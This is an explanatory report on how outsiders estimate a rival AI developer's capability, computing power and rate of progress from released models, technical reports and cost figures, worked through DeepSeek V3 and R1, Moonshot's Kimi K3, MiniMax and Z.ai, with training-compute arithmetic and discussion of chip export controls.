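# Inferring a rival's AI frontier position from its released models and cost claims

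## What outsiders can see of a rival's AI work, and what they want to know

The *frontier position* of an AI developer or country is how capable its best system is, how much computing power it has, and how fast both are growing. Foreign governments, investors and competitors can rarely inspect a developer's data centres or unreleased systems, so they rely largely on *released artefacts*. These are whatever the developer makes public about a model, including the model itself or an online interface to it, a technical report, test scores, a price list and sometimes a cost figure. Twice in eighteen months, artefacts from a Chinese company led people in the United States to revise their estimates within days.

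### January 2025 and July 2026

DeepSeek, an AI company backed by the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer, released a language model called V3 in late December 2024. In January 2025 it added R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. On Monday 27 January, shares of Nvidia, the American company whose chips most AI developers use, fell 17%, erasing $589 billion of market value. The Edge Singapore reported this as the largest one-day loss in US stock-market history. The Nasdaq index fell 3.1% the same day, according to NBC DFW's *Nvidia sheds almost $600 billion in market cap*. DeepSeek had said it trained V3 in about two months for under $6 million, on Nvidia chips of reduced capability, and investors feared that developers who could manage with so little would buy fewer of Nvidia's best chips. Analysts at the brokerage Cantor instead expected cheaper progress to increase the industry's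 demand for computing power, and they told clients to buy.

Moonshot AI, a Beijing startup, unveiled its model Kimi K3 on Thursday 16 July 2026. Gordon reported in *Markets may have just experienced their second DeepSeek shock* (2026) that many observers, including Dario Amodei, head of the US developer Anthropic, had not expected a Chinese model to come so close to the best American ones for another six months. The next day, Nvidia's shares fell 2.2%, the Nasdaq 1.4%, the Tokyo market 4% and the Taipei market 6.5%. This reaction is harder to interpret than the first DeepSeek shock because chip shares had already been falling for weeks (Newsday, 2026) and a war with Iran was pushing up oil prices. Shares of Z.ai, a Chinese competitor of Moonshot, fell almost 30% in Hong Kong, which looks more like worry that Z.ai will lose customers than a judgment about China as a whole.

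### Three quantities

Much of the commentary on both releases did not distinguish between the capability of the rival's best system, the rival's computing power (the chips it can use for research, training and serving customers), and its rate of progress. These three can change independently.

In January 2025, press coverage conflated two DeepSeek models, V3 and R1. *Nvidia sheds $600 billion in market cap* (McKenna, 2025) put V3's sub-$6 million cost figure beside R1's test scores and compared it with the reported cost of OpenAI's reasoning model o1. TechSpot attributed V3's cost and its 2,048 chips to R1. Investors then treated the cost of one training run as a guide to what the whole company had needed. According to TechSpot, the market-intelligence firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek and High-Flyer shared access to around 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips. The two chip counts are compatible,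 because the 2,048 chips used in the training run are about 4% of the 50,000 the companies could access.

In July 2026 Rich Privorotsky, a partner at Goldman Sachs, drew a conclusion about computing power from a model's capability. He warned that the era of expanding computing power might be near its end, as 卜 reported in *Kimi K3再掀“DeepSeek时刻”？* on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. His more careful argument was that Moonshot had made up for a smaller pre-training budget with better methods, and that scaling up was no longer the only way to win.

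That argument, like any inference from a model to the hardware behind it, depends on how capability relates to computing. To a first approximation, a model's capability rises with the amount of computing used to train it multiplied by the efficiency with which the developer's methods turn computing into ability. *Kimi K3* (2026), Moonshot AI's launch announcement, reports an efficiency gain of about 2.5 times over the company's previous model family, K2. If that is right, K3's methods get as much from one unit of computing as K2's got from 2.5. An outsider who sees only that the new model is better cannot tell a 2.5-fold gain in efficiency from 2.5 times as much computing.

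Rate of progress is the hardest of the three to infer from a single release, because measuring a rate requires at least two dated points. Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, wrote that the American lead had "seemingly shrunk from months to weeks". Nine days later Chris McGuire, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), estimated that China was six to eight months behind, with the gap holding steady, partly because a British and American government test had found K3 well short of the leaders at hacking. Both writers estimated the gap, which can stay constant while both sides speed up. K3 fell from third in the world on one composite index in July to ninth by mid-September, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). American developers had released newer models in the meantime.

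### How developers make and serve a large model

A language model is a very large mathematical function whose adjustable numbers are called *parameters*, or weights. It reads and writes text in *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words. In *pre-training*, the developer has the model predict each next token in trillions of tokens of text, and adjusts the parameters after every batch to improve its predictions. In *post-training*, the developer makes this text predictor useful by fine-tuning it on example answers and applying reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers so that the model produces them more often.

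Many recent large models, including V3 and K3, are mixtures of experts. Much of the network is divided into blocks called experts, and a small routing component picks a few of them for each token. The parameters used for a given token are the *active parameters*. V3 has 671 billion parameters in total and 37 billion active. K3 has 2.8 trillion in total. Moonshot's announcement gave no active count, but it did state that the model uses 16 of 896 experts at a time. Multiplying 2.8 trillion by 16/896 gives 50 billion. The true active count should be somewhat higher, since some parts of the network run on every token.

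The distinction matters because *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training, grows roughly in proportion to active parameters multiplied by training tokens. Developers more often report *GPU-hours*. One GPU-hour is one AI chip working for one hour. Converting GPU-hours to FLOP requires the chip's peak speed and its *utilisation*, the share of that peak the training run achieves.

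DeepSeek-AI reported in *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) that it pre-trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens at 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion. That makes 2.664 million GPU-hours, or about 54 days on a cluster of 2,048 chips. Extending the length of text the model could handle took another 119,000 GPU-hours, and post-training took 5,000. These figures cover only the *final training run*, which produced the released model, and exclude earlier experiments and discarded attempts.

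Serving a trained model, also known as inference, means loading its weights into the memory of a group of chips and running each customer's tokens through them. Total parameters matter as well as active ones, because the whole model has to sit in memory even if each token uses only a small part of it. K3's weights are a 1.56-terabyte download, as Willison noted in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026), and Moonshot recommends running them on systems of 64 or more AI chips. One analyst quoted in Ji and Pedone's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* (2026) thought that running K3 well takes Nvidia racks costing $4 million to $6 million each. Serving uses the same stock of chips as research and training, so a developer with many customers may have few left for the next model.

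K3 is an *open-weight* model, meaning anyone can download its parameters and run it if they have the hardware. Moonshot opened its interface on 16 July and published the weights on 27 July, together with a technical report and some of its training software, according to Lv (2026), in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*. With a closed model, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol or Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, customers send requests to the developer's servers and never hold the parameters. Open weights let outsiders count the parameters and test the model for as long as they like, without the developer watching. Outsiders still cannot learn from the weights how many tokens went into training, which chips were used, or how many attempts failed first.

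### Why a Chinese developer's hardware is in dispute

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. The first rules barred Nvidia's H100, then its leading chip. Nvidia responded with the H800 for the Chinese market, which computes nearly as fast as the H100 but has slower links between chips. The United States barred the H800 a year later, and Nvidia designed the much slower H20 to comply with the new limits. The Trump administration blocked the H20 in April 2025 and lifted the block three months later, according to Built In's *A Guide to How America Controls Nvidia Chip Exports to China*. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the stronger H200 in return for a payment to the government, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026).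 Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips remained barred.

A chip's legal status therefore depends on its type and on when and where the developer got it. DeepSeek could name H800s in its V3 report without embarrassment because Nvidia had sold them lawfully until late 2023. That was not true of H100s, and SemiAnalysis included 10,000 of them in its estimate of DeepSeek's stock. As of September 2025, the Congressional Research Service, in *U.S. Export Controls and China*, still counted computing rented from third parties among the parts of the chip supply chain open to China.

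The dispute became public with Moonshot's Kimi K3. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said in July 2026 that Moonshot had acquired servers with GB300s, which are Blackwell chips, and had used others in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". *White House: Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (Stan, 2026) reported the accusation and that Nvidia's chief executive disagreed. O'Brien noted in *A Chinese Pink Floyd fan is giving Claude and Chat their own* (2026) that Moonshot had not said which chips it used to train K3, though it is a partner of the Chinese chipmaker Huawei.

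Silence of this kind is weak evidence, because admitting to the use of American chips could cause a developer trouble in both Washington and Beijing. Naming barred chips would invite American penalties and expose whoever supplied them. Beijing wants Chinese companies to avoid American chips "unless absolutely necessary", according to CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*. *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3* (Ferreira, 2026) treated the alleged purchases as a breach of Chinese import controls too. So a developer with smuggled Blackwells and one with lawful H200s both have a reason to keep quiet. A developer that had trained wholly on Chinese chips would probably advertise it, as the food-delivery company Meituan did for its LongCat 2.0 model in June 2026. Moonshot's silence is therefore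 slight evidence against all-Chinese training, but it gives almost no indication of whether any American chips were lawful.

### What each artefact bears on

| Released artefact | What outsiders can learn from it | Quantity it bears on | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | Parameter counts; results of outsiders' own tests | Capability | Training tokens, chips, failed runs |
| Interface to the model | Results of outsiders' own tests; speed and outages | Capability; computing power for serving, weakly | Model size; how many chips serve it |
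| Technical report | Tokens, GPU-hours, chip type, methods | Computing power used in one run | The rest of the stock |
| Developer's benchmark scores | Performance under conditions the developer chose | Capability | Whether test questions were in the training data |
| Price list | A rough guide to the cost of serving | Computing power, weakly | Profit margin or subsidy |
| Cost figure | GPU-hours multiplied by an assumed rent | Computing power used in one run | Research, staff, chips owned |
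| Dates of successive releases | How quickly public models improve | Rate of progress | How long each model waited before release |

### A floor without a ceiling

A released model shows what its maker can do at least, not at most. If $M$ is the set of all models a developer has on a given day, $R$ the subset it has released, and $c(m)$ the capability of model $m$, then

$$\max_{m \in R} c(m) \;\le\; \max_{m \in M} c(m),$$

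with equality only when nothing in-house beats the best public model. DeepSeek and Moonshot have both given glimpses of the difference. DeepSeek's engineers used models from the R1 series to improve V3's reasoning, and described this in the V3 report, weeks before the public could try R1. Late in K3's development, according to Moonshot, an early version of the model was already doing most of the team's work on optimising low-level chip code.

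Hardware and release dates also give only bounds. A developer that trained a model on 2,048 chips had access to at least that many, and may have had access to fifty thousand. It had reached the model's level of capability by the release date, possibly months earlier.

The floor is the model's real ability, which can differ from its published score. Clumsy prompting or built-in refusals can lower a score, so CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, working with its British counterpart, switched off the safeguards on closed American models before comparing them with K3. Leaked test questions can inflate a score, which then can't be used as a floor. The White House has also accused Moonshot of training K3 on the outputs of Claude Fable. If this is true, K3 is no less capable, but it is weaker evidence of how fast Moonshot could advance without a stronger model to copy.

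An upper limit on a rival's AI capabilities has to come from evidence about inputs, above all the number of chips the developer could have bought or rented. Smuggling and offshore rental make that number uncertain for Chinese developers.

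## What the DeepSeek V3 and R1 cost figures include

DeepSeek published cost figures of $5.576 million for V3 in December 2024 and $294,000 for R1 in September 2025. It calculated both by multiplying GPU-hours by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The V3 calculation is in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, and the R1 calculation is in the supplement to the DeepSeek-AI Team's *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (*Nature*, 2025).

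| Model | Stage | H800 GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3 | Context extension | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3 | Post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| V3 | Total | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |
| R1 | Training of R1-Zero, a forerunner | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| R1 | Creation of fine-tuning data | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | Training of R1 itself | 41,000 | $82,000 |
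| R1 | Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

### V3: $5.576 million

Pre-training makes up 96% of the V3 total. DeepSeek's pre-training figure is exactly the number of tokens multiplied by the GPU-hours per token, with nothing added for interrupted or repeated work. That may be right, since DeepSeek reported that it never had to go back to an earlier saved copy of the model. Outsiders can check the GPU-hours against the model's size, but the dollar figure also depends on the rental price assumed for each GPU-hour.

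The $5.576 million figure is what V3's final run would have cost a customer who rented H800s at $2 an hour. The rent is hypothetical, because DeepSeek mostly runs its own data centres, according to *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), a SemiAnalysis post estimating the company's hardware. The total would be $4.2 million at $1.50 an hour and $8.4 million at $3.00, and no plausible rent would bring it to $100 million.

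The costs DeepSeek left out matter much more. DeepSeek says its total excludes earlier research and "ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". In an ablation experiment, researchers train a model with one component removed or changed to see how much that component contributes. DeepSeek ran several for V3, including a comparison of 8-bit with 16-bit arithmetic. V3 also reuses two main design features from its predecessor, V2, so V2's training served in part as research for V3. One of those features, multi-head latent attention, reduces the memory a model needs while it generates text. Patel and colleagues wrote that a whole team spent several months developing it.

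The figure of 5,000 GPU-hours for post-training is incomplete in a sense, because the V3 table has no entry for training the R1-series model that DeepSeek used at that stage.

### R1: $294,000

DeepSeek published no cost figure when it released R1. The *Nature* supplement filled the gap eight months later, and its arithmetic holds up. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, which learned to reason by reinforcement learning without any example answers, on 512 H800s for about 198 hours. It then trained R1 on the same number of chips for about 80 hours. With 5,000 GPU-hours for data,

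$$512 \times 198 + 512 \times 80 + 5{,}000 = 147{,}336 \text{ GPU-hours},$$

which rounds to the published 147,000. There is one small looseness. DeepSeek described the R1 run as taking about four days, or roughly 80 hours, and four full days would be 96 hours. That would add about $16,000.

A larger issue is that the $294,000 figure for R1 excludes the cost of its base model. DeepSeek trained both R1-Zero and R1 on top of V3-Base, which is V3 after pre-training but before post-training. Training V3-Base had already taken 2.783 million GPU-hours. Someone starting from scratch would therefore need about 2.93 million GPU-hours, or $5.86 million at the same rental rate, and R1's own stage would be 5% of that. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek-R1* had already criticized this confusion between the pre-training and reinforcement learning phases. The confusion persisted in ITPro's *DeepSeek's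 R1 model training costs pour cold water*, which compared the $294,000 with a forecast by Dario Amodei that building a new model could one day cost over $100 billion.

The R1 total also omits experiments that DeepSeek describes in the same supplement but does not list in the cost table. DeepSeek compared two reinforcement learning algorithms on a smaller model, trained a 32-billion-parameter model with the R1-Zero method, and fine-tuned six other models on R1's data.

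The US$294,000 figure also excludes preparatory work on a 30-billion-parameter model, for which DeepSeek used A100s, an older Nvidia chip. CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train* reported that this was the first time DeepSeek had acknowledged owning A100s. The American export rules of October 2022 covered A100s, but owning them is not evidence of smuggling, because DeepSeek's parent, High-Flyer, bought 10,000 in 2021, before the rules took effect. In June 2025, American officials made the more serious allegation that DeepSeek had large volumes of H100s obtained after the ban. Nvidia replied that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s. The supplement doesn't settle that dispute, because it lists the chips DeepSeek used for particular jobs, not all the chips it had.

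### Four costs under one name

Press coverage of the two figures used "cost" for at least four different quantities.

- The *rental value of the final run* is the GPU-hours of the final training run multiplied by a market rent. Both DeepSeek figures are of this kind.
- *Research compute* is the cost of all the computing a developer uses for research and development over some period. It includes final runs, experiments, failed attempts, the generation of training data and models that never come out.
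- *Hardware owned* is the purchase price of the developer's chips and servers. They last for years, and the developer can use them for many models, for customers, or for something other than AI.
- *Total company spending* adds the cost of serving customers, salaries, marketing and administration to research compute.

If a developer's research jobs in some period take $h_1, h_2, \dots, h_n$ GPU-hours, the rent is $p$ per GPU-hour, and $F$ is the set of jobs that were final runs, then

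$$C_{\text{final}} = p\sum_{i \in F} h_i, \qquad C_{\text{research}} = p\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i, \qquad f = \frac{C_{\text{final}}}{C_{\text{research}}}.$$

An outsider who knows only $C_{\text{final}}$ must estimate the share $f$ to calculate research compute. The formula cannot be used to calculate how much hardware a company owns, because the company can rent every chip it uses or own far more than its research requires.

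Comparing costs makes sense only when they are the same kind of cost. V3's $5.576 million is best compared with the training cost of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which V3 roughly matched on several tests. Patel and colleagues put that cost at tens of millions of dollars. DeepSeek still has a real advantage, but it is far smaller than if V3's figure were compared with the billions that Anthropic had raised from investors. Part of the advantage came from training later, because the computing needed for a given capability falls about fourfold each year, according to estimates that Patel and colleagues cited.

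### What SemiAnalysis estimated

On 31 January 2025, SemiAnalysis published an estimate of roughly 50,000 Hopper chips, made up of around 10,000 H800s, around 10,000 H100s, and H20s. DeepSeek had many more H20s on order. SemiAnalysis put the servers at about $1.6 billion and the cost of operating them at $944 million. High-Flyer also used the chips for trading.

Patel and colleagues wrote that they were "confident" the group had invested more than $500 million in chips, but introduced their counts of H800s, H100s and all Hoppers with the weaker "we believe". They referred readers to SemiAnalysis's own model of the chip market for the detail. An industry analyst can learn a good deal from suppliers and shipment data, but these are still an outside firm's estimates, and DeepSeek has not confirmed them.

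Later figures from DeepSeek cast doubt on at least one of the firm's inferences. Patel and colleagues argued that DeepSeek hadn't disclosed how much computing R1 used because the amount would reveal more chips than it admitted to having, and they cited the computing needed to generate synthetic training data. DeepSeek later said that generating the data took 5,000 GPU-hours. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the preprint version of the *Nature* paper, this produced about 800,000 example answers. DeepSeek has an interest in reporting low numbers, so its figures don't settle the question. But if they are accurate, R1 needed only 512 chips at a time, and DeepSeek had some other reason for not disclosing the amount in January.

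The $1.6 billion and the $5.576 million are compatible because they measure different things. Running continuously, the 20,000 H800s and H100s would supply 480,000 GPU-hours a day, enough for the whole V3 run in under six days, even without the much slower H20s. In practice, DeepSeek used only a small part of its stock for the run and had the rest free for other work.

The two costings also roughly agree on the price of a GPU-hour. Servers and operations together cost $2.54 billion, or about $51,000 for each of 50,000 GPUs. If that covers four years and the GPUs are busy 70% of the time, each GPU-hour of work costs about $2.07. Patel and colleagues did not dispute the number of GPU-hours, but they objected to how people used the $6 million figure. They compared this to mistaking the cost of one item on a product's bill of materials for the cost of the whole product.

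### How much of research compute goes into final runs

The first estimate of the share $f$ is based on OpenAI's spending. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, started from press reports about documents that OpenAI had shown investors in September 2024. OpenAI expected to spend $3 billion on training compute that year. It also expected to record $1 billion for research compute, a cost it was spreading over several years. Epoch assumed two years and so counted $2 billion, for a total of $5 billion. It then estimated that the final training runs of the models OpenAI released or announced from the second quarter of 2024 to the first quarter of 2025 cost roughly $500 million.

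Both parts of that ratio are uncertain. The spending figures relied on projections for the last quarter of the year. For GPT-4.5, one of the largest models in the set, Epoch assumed 40,000 to 100,000 chips, 90 to 165 days and a rent of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip per hour. Those ranges give a cost between $130 million and $1.2 billion. The true share could easily be 5% or 20%, but could hardly be 80%.

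Two Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax, released audited accounts when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) took research compute spending from the listing documents and made their own estimates of what the final training runs cost. By their calculation, final runs accounted for 22.6% of research compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI. The two Chinese companies spent at most about a twentieth of what OpenAI spent on research compute, so the low share is not limited to very large developers.

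Denain and Wu's cost estimates for the final runs are rough because they had to convert FLOP into dollars using assumed utilisation and rental prices. The estimated training cost of one video model, MiniMax's Hailuo 02, ranges from $5 million to $51 million. Excluding the Hailuo models lowers MiniMax's share to 12.2%, but that figure is too low because the denominator still includes research spending on Hailuo. Z.ai's share is probably too high because its disclosed figure covers only computing services bought from other companies, and it also had some equipment of its own.

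Z.ai's accounts also show that a single line can mislead. The *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025* of Knowledge Atlas, Z.ai's listed name, shows capital expenditure falling by 84%, from RMB 462 million to RMB 75 million. It fell because the company switched from leasing equipment, which counts as capital expenditure, to buying computing as a service, which doesn't. An outsider who tracked only that line would wrongly conclude that the company was running out of money or chips. Research and development expenses rose 45% that year to RMB 3.18 billion, partly because of higher fees to computing suppliers. They rose by a third in the first half of 2026 from a year earlier, according to the company's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026*.

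If the $5.87 million for V3 and R1 together were between 9.6% and 22.6% of the spending on research compute behind them, the total would be $26 million to $61 million. This is a loose extrapolation from three companies, and DeepSeek's other models would need their own research. Still, $61 million would pay for only about 64 days' use of the 20,000 H800s and H100s in SemiAnalysis's estimate. Serving customers and High-Flyer's trading would take up some of the remaining capacity. The rest would mean that DeepSeek experiments far more per released model than the other three companies, obtained many of the chips late, or has fewer than SemiAnalysis thinks. The cost figures cannot distinguish between these explanations.

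The share $f$ may also depend on whether a developer is at the frontier or following. A company at the frontier has to find out which ideas work, while a follower can skip many of the experiments by reading the leader's papers, studying its models or training on their outputs. Denain and Wu therefore expected $f$ to be higher among followers, but they drew no conclusion because MiniMax fit that expectation and Z.ai did not. If they were right, a follower's low total cost is weak evidence that it could have reached the frontier first for the same money.

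The compute used for a lab's final training runs can fall while its total research compute rises, so judging the lab's effort by its final runs can get the direction wrong. OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final run than for GPT-4.5's, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)*. Over the same period, its annual spending on research compute was rising from about $5 billion to a projected $9 billion.

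### One year of MiniMax, stated in four ways

MiniMax is the best company for a worked example because its accounts separate training from serving. In its listing document, MiniMax reported $140.6 million of training-related cloud spending for 2024, of which $103.1 million fell in the first nine months. It reported another $142.4 million for the first nine months of 2025. The twelve months from October 2024 to September 2025 therefore come to

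$$140.6 - 103.1 + 142.4 = \$179.9 \text{ million}.$$

"Training-related" here includes experiments with model designs, large-scale evaluation and early prototypes as well as the training of released models, so it is a good match for research compute.

Denain and Wu say they used these same twelve months, but the $141 million total they print for MiniMax is for calendar 2024. Their 22.6% seems to be based on the larger sum, $179.9 million. They put Hailuo 02's $18 million at about 40% of the cost of all final runs, which implies that those runs cost about $45 million in total. That is closer to 22.6% of $179.9 million, which is $41 million, than to 22.6% of $141 million, which is $32 million.

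MiniMax owned practically no hardware. It has no training clusters of its own, which it calls a "light-asset" strategy, as ChinaTalk's *Zhipu and MiniMax IPO* noted. For total spending, the same subtraction and addition gives $231 million for research and development including staff, $49 million for cost of sales (mostly computing for customers), $73 million for sales and marketing, and $27 million for administration.

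| Kind of cost | MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Rental value of final runs | About $41 million | $5.6 million for V3, plus $0.3 million for R1 |
| Research compute | $180 million | Undisclosed |
| Hardware owned | Close to zero | About $1.6 billion, shared with High-Flyer (SemiAnalysis's estimate) |
| Total company spending | $379 million | Undisclosed |

A journalist could truthfully write that MiniMax's models cost $41 million, $180 million or $379 million, or that the company built them without owning a cluster. The last claim is the most misleading guide to how much computing power the company used. At $2 an hour, $180 million rents about 90 million GPU-hours, equivalent to more than 10,000 chips running all year. Buying that many chips would have cost around $330 million at SemiAnalysis's implied price of $32,000 per chip with its server.

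The company's losses can't substitute for any of the four. MiniMax's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists a loss of $1.87 billion for the year and an adjusted loss of $251 million. The adjustment removes share-based pay, listing expenses and, above all, changes in the book value of investors' preferred shares. Those changes involved no spending, on computing or anything else.

### An unofficial figure: Kimi K2 Thinking

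Unlike DeepSeek's figures, the reported training cost of Kimi K2 Thinking, a reasoning model that Moonshot released in November 2025, came from an unnamed source, who told CNBC it was $4.6 million. A few days later, Moonshot's team said in a Reddit question-and-answer session that the number was not official and that the training cost was hard to quantify because a major part of it was research and experiments.

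At $2 an hour, $4.6 million would buy 2.3 million GPU-hours. But the report did not include GPU-hours, a rental rate or the chip type, or specify whether the $4.6 million covered pre-training K2, the model on which K2 Thinking is built. If it did, Moonshot used slightly less computing than DeepSeek used for V3. If it covered only the added reasoning training, Moonshot used nearly sixteen times as much as DeepSeek reported for R1, which would suggest that Moonshot is much better supplied with computing power. Moonshot's reply is consistent with either reading, and with the figure being wrong.

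## Checking a reported training run by arithmetic

Outsiders can check DeepSeek's figures for V3, unlike the figure for K2 Thinking, because DeepSeek published the GPU-hours together with the model's size, the number of training tokens and the type of chip. These facts constrain one another because training a model of a given size on a given amount of text takes a predictable number of arithmetic operations, and a chip can perform only so many per hour.

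### Six operations per parameter per token

The standard estimate of training compute is

$$C \approx 6ND,$$

where $N$ is the number of active parameters and $D$ is the number of training tokens.

The 6 is the number of operations performed with each parameter for each token during training. In the forward pass, when the model makes its prediction, the chip multiplies the parameter by an incoming value and adds the result to a running sum, which is two operations. In the backward pass, the training software works out how to change the parameters to improve the prediction. This takes four operations: one multiply-and-add to find how the error depends on the parameter, and another to carry the error back to the previous layer.

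For V3's pre-training,

$$6 \times (37 \times 10^{9}) \times (14.8 \times 10^{12}) \approx 3.3 \times 10^{24} \text{ FLOP}.$$

The rule leaves out some of the work in attention, the part of the network that relates each token to earlier ones. That work grows with the length of the text. DeepSeek pre-trained V3 on stretches of about 4,000 tokens, short enough that the omission is probably around 10%.

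### From operations to utilisation

DeepSeek's 2.664 million GPU-hours of pre-training are 9.59 billion GPU-seconds, so each chip averaged

$$\frac{3.29 \times 10^{24}}{9.59 \times 10^{9}} \approx 3.4 \times 10^{14} \text{ FLOP per second}.$$

Dividing this by the chip's peak speed gives the utilisation. But an H800 has several peak speeds. It works twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, and DeepSeek did most of V3's heavy arithmetic in 8 bits. Nvidia also made the H800 in two versions, a PCIe card and a faster module called SXM.

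| Assumed peak | FLOP per second | V3's utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| SXM, 16-bit | 0.99 × 10¹⁵ | 35% |
| PCIe, 8-bit | 1.51 × 10¹⁵ | 23% |
| SXM, 8-bit | 1.98 × 10¹⁵ | 17% |

Epoch AI assumed PCIe cards and calculated a utilization of about 23%. DeepSeek later wrote in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) that its H800s are the SXM type, which lowers the figure to 17%. The true figure is slightly higher because some operations ran in 16 bits. The two card types are easy to mix up, and Denain and Wu used the SXM peak for 16-bit training but the PCIe peak for 8-bit training.

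All three results are believable. Denain and Wu assumed utilisation of 15% to 35% for pre-training on H800s. The check would still have exposed a badly understated figure. V3's pre-training would have needed about 460,000 GPU-hours even at 100% utilisation on the fastest setting, so a lower claim could not have been true. A claim below about 1.3 million would have implied utilisation above 35%, which would have been surprisingly high for this chip and this kind of model.

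DeepSeek reported twice that many GPU-hours. Epoch AI therefore thought the public scepticism was misplaced and the reported figure was, if anything, high. It was puzzled that the run had needed so much computing time. Part of the reason is that V3's experts are spread across many chips, which have to keep exchanging data.

### What the weights confirm and what they leave to trust

Anyone who downloads V3 can count its parameters. Epoch AI did a version of this from the model's configuration file. V3 has 58 layers with experts, 256 selectable experts in each layer, and three matrices of 2,048 by 7,168 numbers in each expert:

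$$58 \times 256 \times 3 \times 2{,}048 \times 7{,}168 \approx 654 \text{ billion}.$$

About 17 billion of the 671 billion parameters are in the parts of the model that every token uses, and the other 654 billion are in the experts. Each token uses 8 of the 256 experts, so one thirty-second of the 654 billion, or about 20 billion, is active. Adding the 17 billion gives 37 billion, which matches the figure DeepSeek reported.

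There is no similar way to count the training tokens. The 14.8 trillion figure comes only from DeepSeek, and the utilisation check is a poor test of it. If DeepSeek had trained on twice as many tokens in the GPU-hours it reported, utilisation would have been about 35% of the SXM 8-bit peak, which is high but not absurd. The check can reveal a GPU-hour figure that is too small for the declared number of tokens, but not two figures that are wrong in the same proportion. If DeepSeek had halved both the tokens and the GPU-hours in its report, the published numbers would imply the same utilisation as the true ones.

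Outsiders also have to trust DeepSeek about how many runs it made and where its training text came from. Training on a token takes six operations per parameter whether a person or another company's model wrote it. If a stronger model wrote some of the training data, $6ND$ doesn't include the computing that went into that model.

### A second calculation of V3's GPU-hours

Press (2025), in *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics*, checked V3's reported training run with a general formula for the computation needed to train a language model. The formula's inputs include the number of layers, the width of the network and the length of text the model processes at once. For V3 it gave $2.9 \times 10^{24}$ operations. Assuming each chip sustains 300 trillion operations a second, Press converted this to about 2.5 million GPU-hours. DeepSeek reported 2.8 million for the whole run.

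The match is close partly by luck, because two of the assumptions push in opposite directions. Press assumed that DeepSeek trained mostly on stretches of 32,000 tokens, which increases the compute needed for attention. DeepSeek lengthened the text to 32,000 tokens only after pre-training, in a stage that took 4% of the GPU-hours. Press also counted a multiplication and an addition together as one operation, though they count as two in chip makers' figures and in the $6ND$ rule. Correcting both assumptions gives about $3.7 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP and 3.4 million GPU-hours at the same chip speed. The GPU-hours are still within about a quarter of the reported pre-training figure, which is decent agreement for a formula this general.

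This check isn't fully independent. Without the attention term, Press's formula reduces to three multiply-and-add steps per parameter per token, which gives the same factor of 6. The figure of 14.8 trillion tokens also comes from DeepSeek. Press supports it with a common rule of thumb of 20 training tokens per parameter, which gives 13.4 trillion tokens for 671 billion parameters. But developers often depart from this rule, and DeepSeek itself later trained a model on about 113 tokens per parameter.

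### R1: an outside estimate that DeepSeek later tested

In January 2025, eight months before DeepSeek published its own figures, Epoch AI estimated the compute used for R1's extra training. Comparing the two shows how well such estimates work when the developer omits some inputs.

At each step of R1's reinforcement learning, the model wrote several answers to each of a set of questions. Epoch AI's estimate for the main phase, which produced R1-Zero, was

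$$C = \text{steps} \times \text{questions} \times \text{answers} \times \text{tokens per answer} \times N \times 8.$$

The multiplier is 8 here because V3's attention requires an unusual amount of arithmetic. At the lengths involved, it roughly doubles the forward pass from two operations to four, while the backward pass stays at about four. Epoch AI read the number of steps and the answer length off DeepSeek's graphs. It had to estimate the number of questions per step and answers per question from DeepSeek's earlier work alone, and it named these as the largest source of uncertainty.

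The updated version of *DeepSeek-R1* gives the real settings. DeepSeek still hasn't stated the total number of tokens, so the right-hand column below keeps Epoch AI's average of 4,000 tokens per answer.

| R1-Zero | Epoch AI's estimate, January 2025 | From DeepSeek's later figures |
|---|---|---|
| Training steps | 8,000 | 10,400 |
| Questions per step | 1,024 | 32 |
| Answers per question | 64 | 16 |
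| Answers per step | 65,536 | 512 |
| Tokens generated | 2.1 trillion | 21 billion |
| Training compute | 6.1 × 10²³ FLOP | 6.3 × 10²¹ FLOP |
| GPU-hours | About 500,000 | 101,000 |
| Utilisation (PCIe, 8-bit peak) | About 23% | About 1% |

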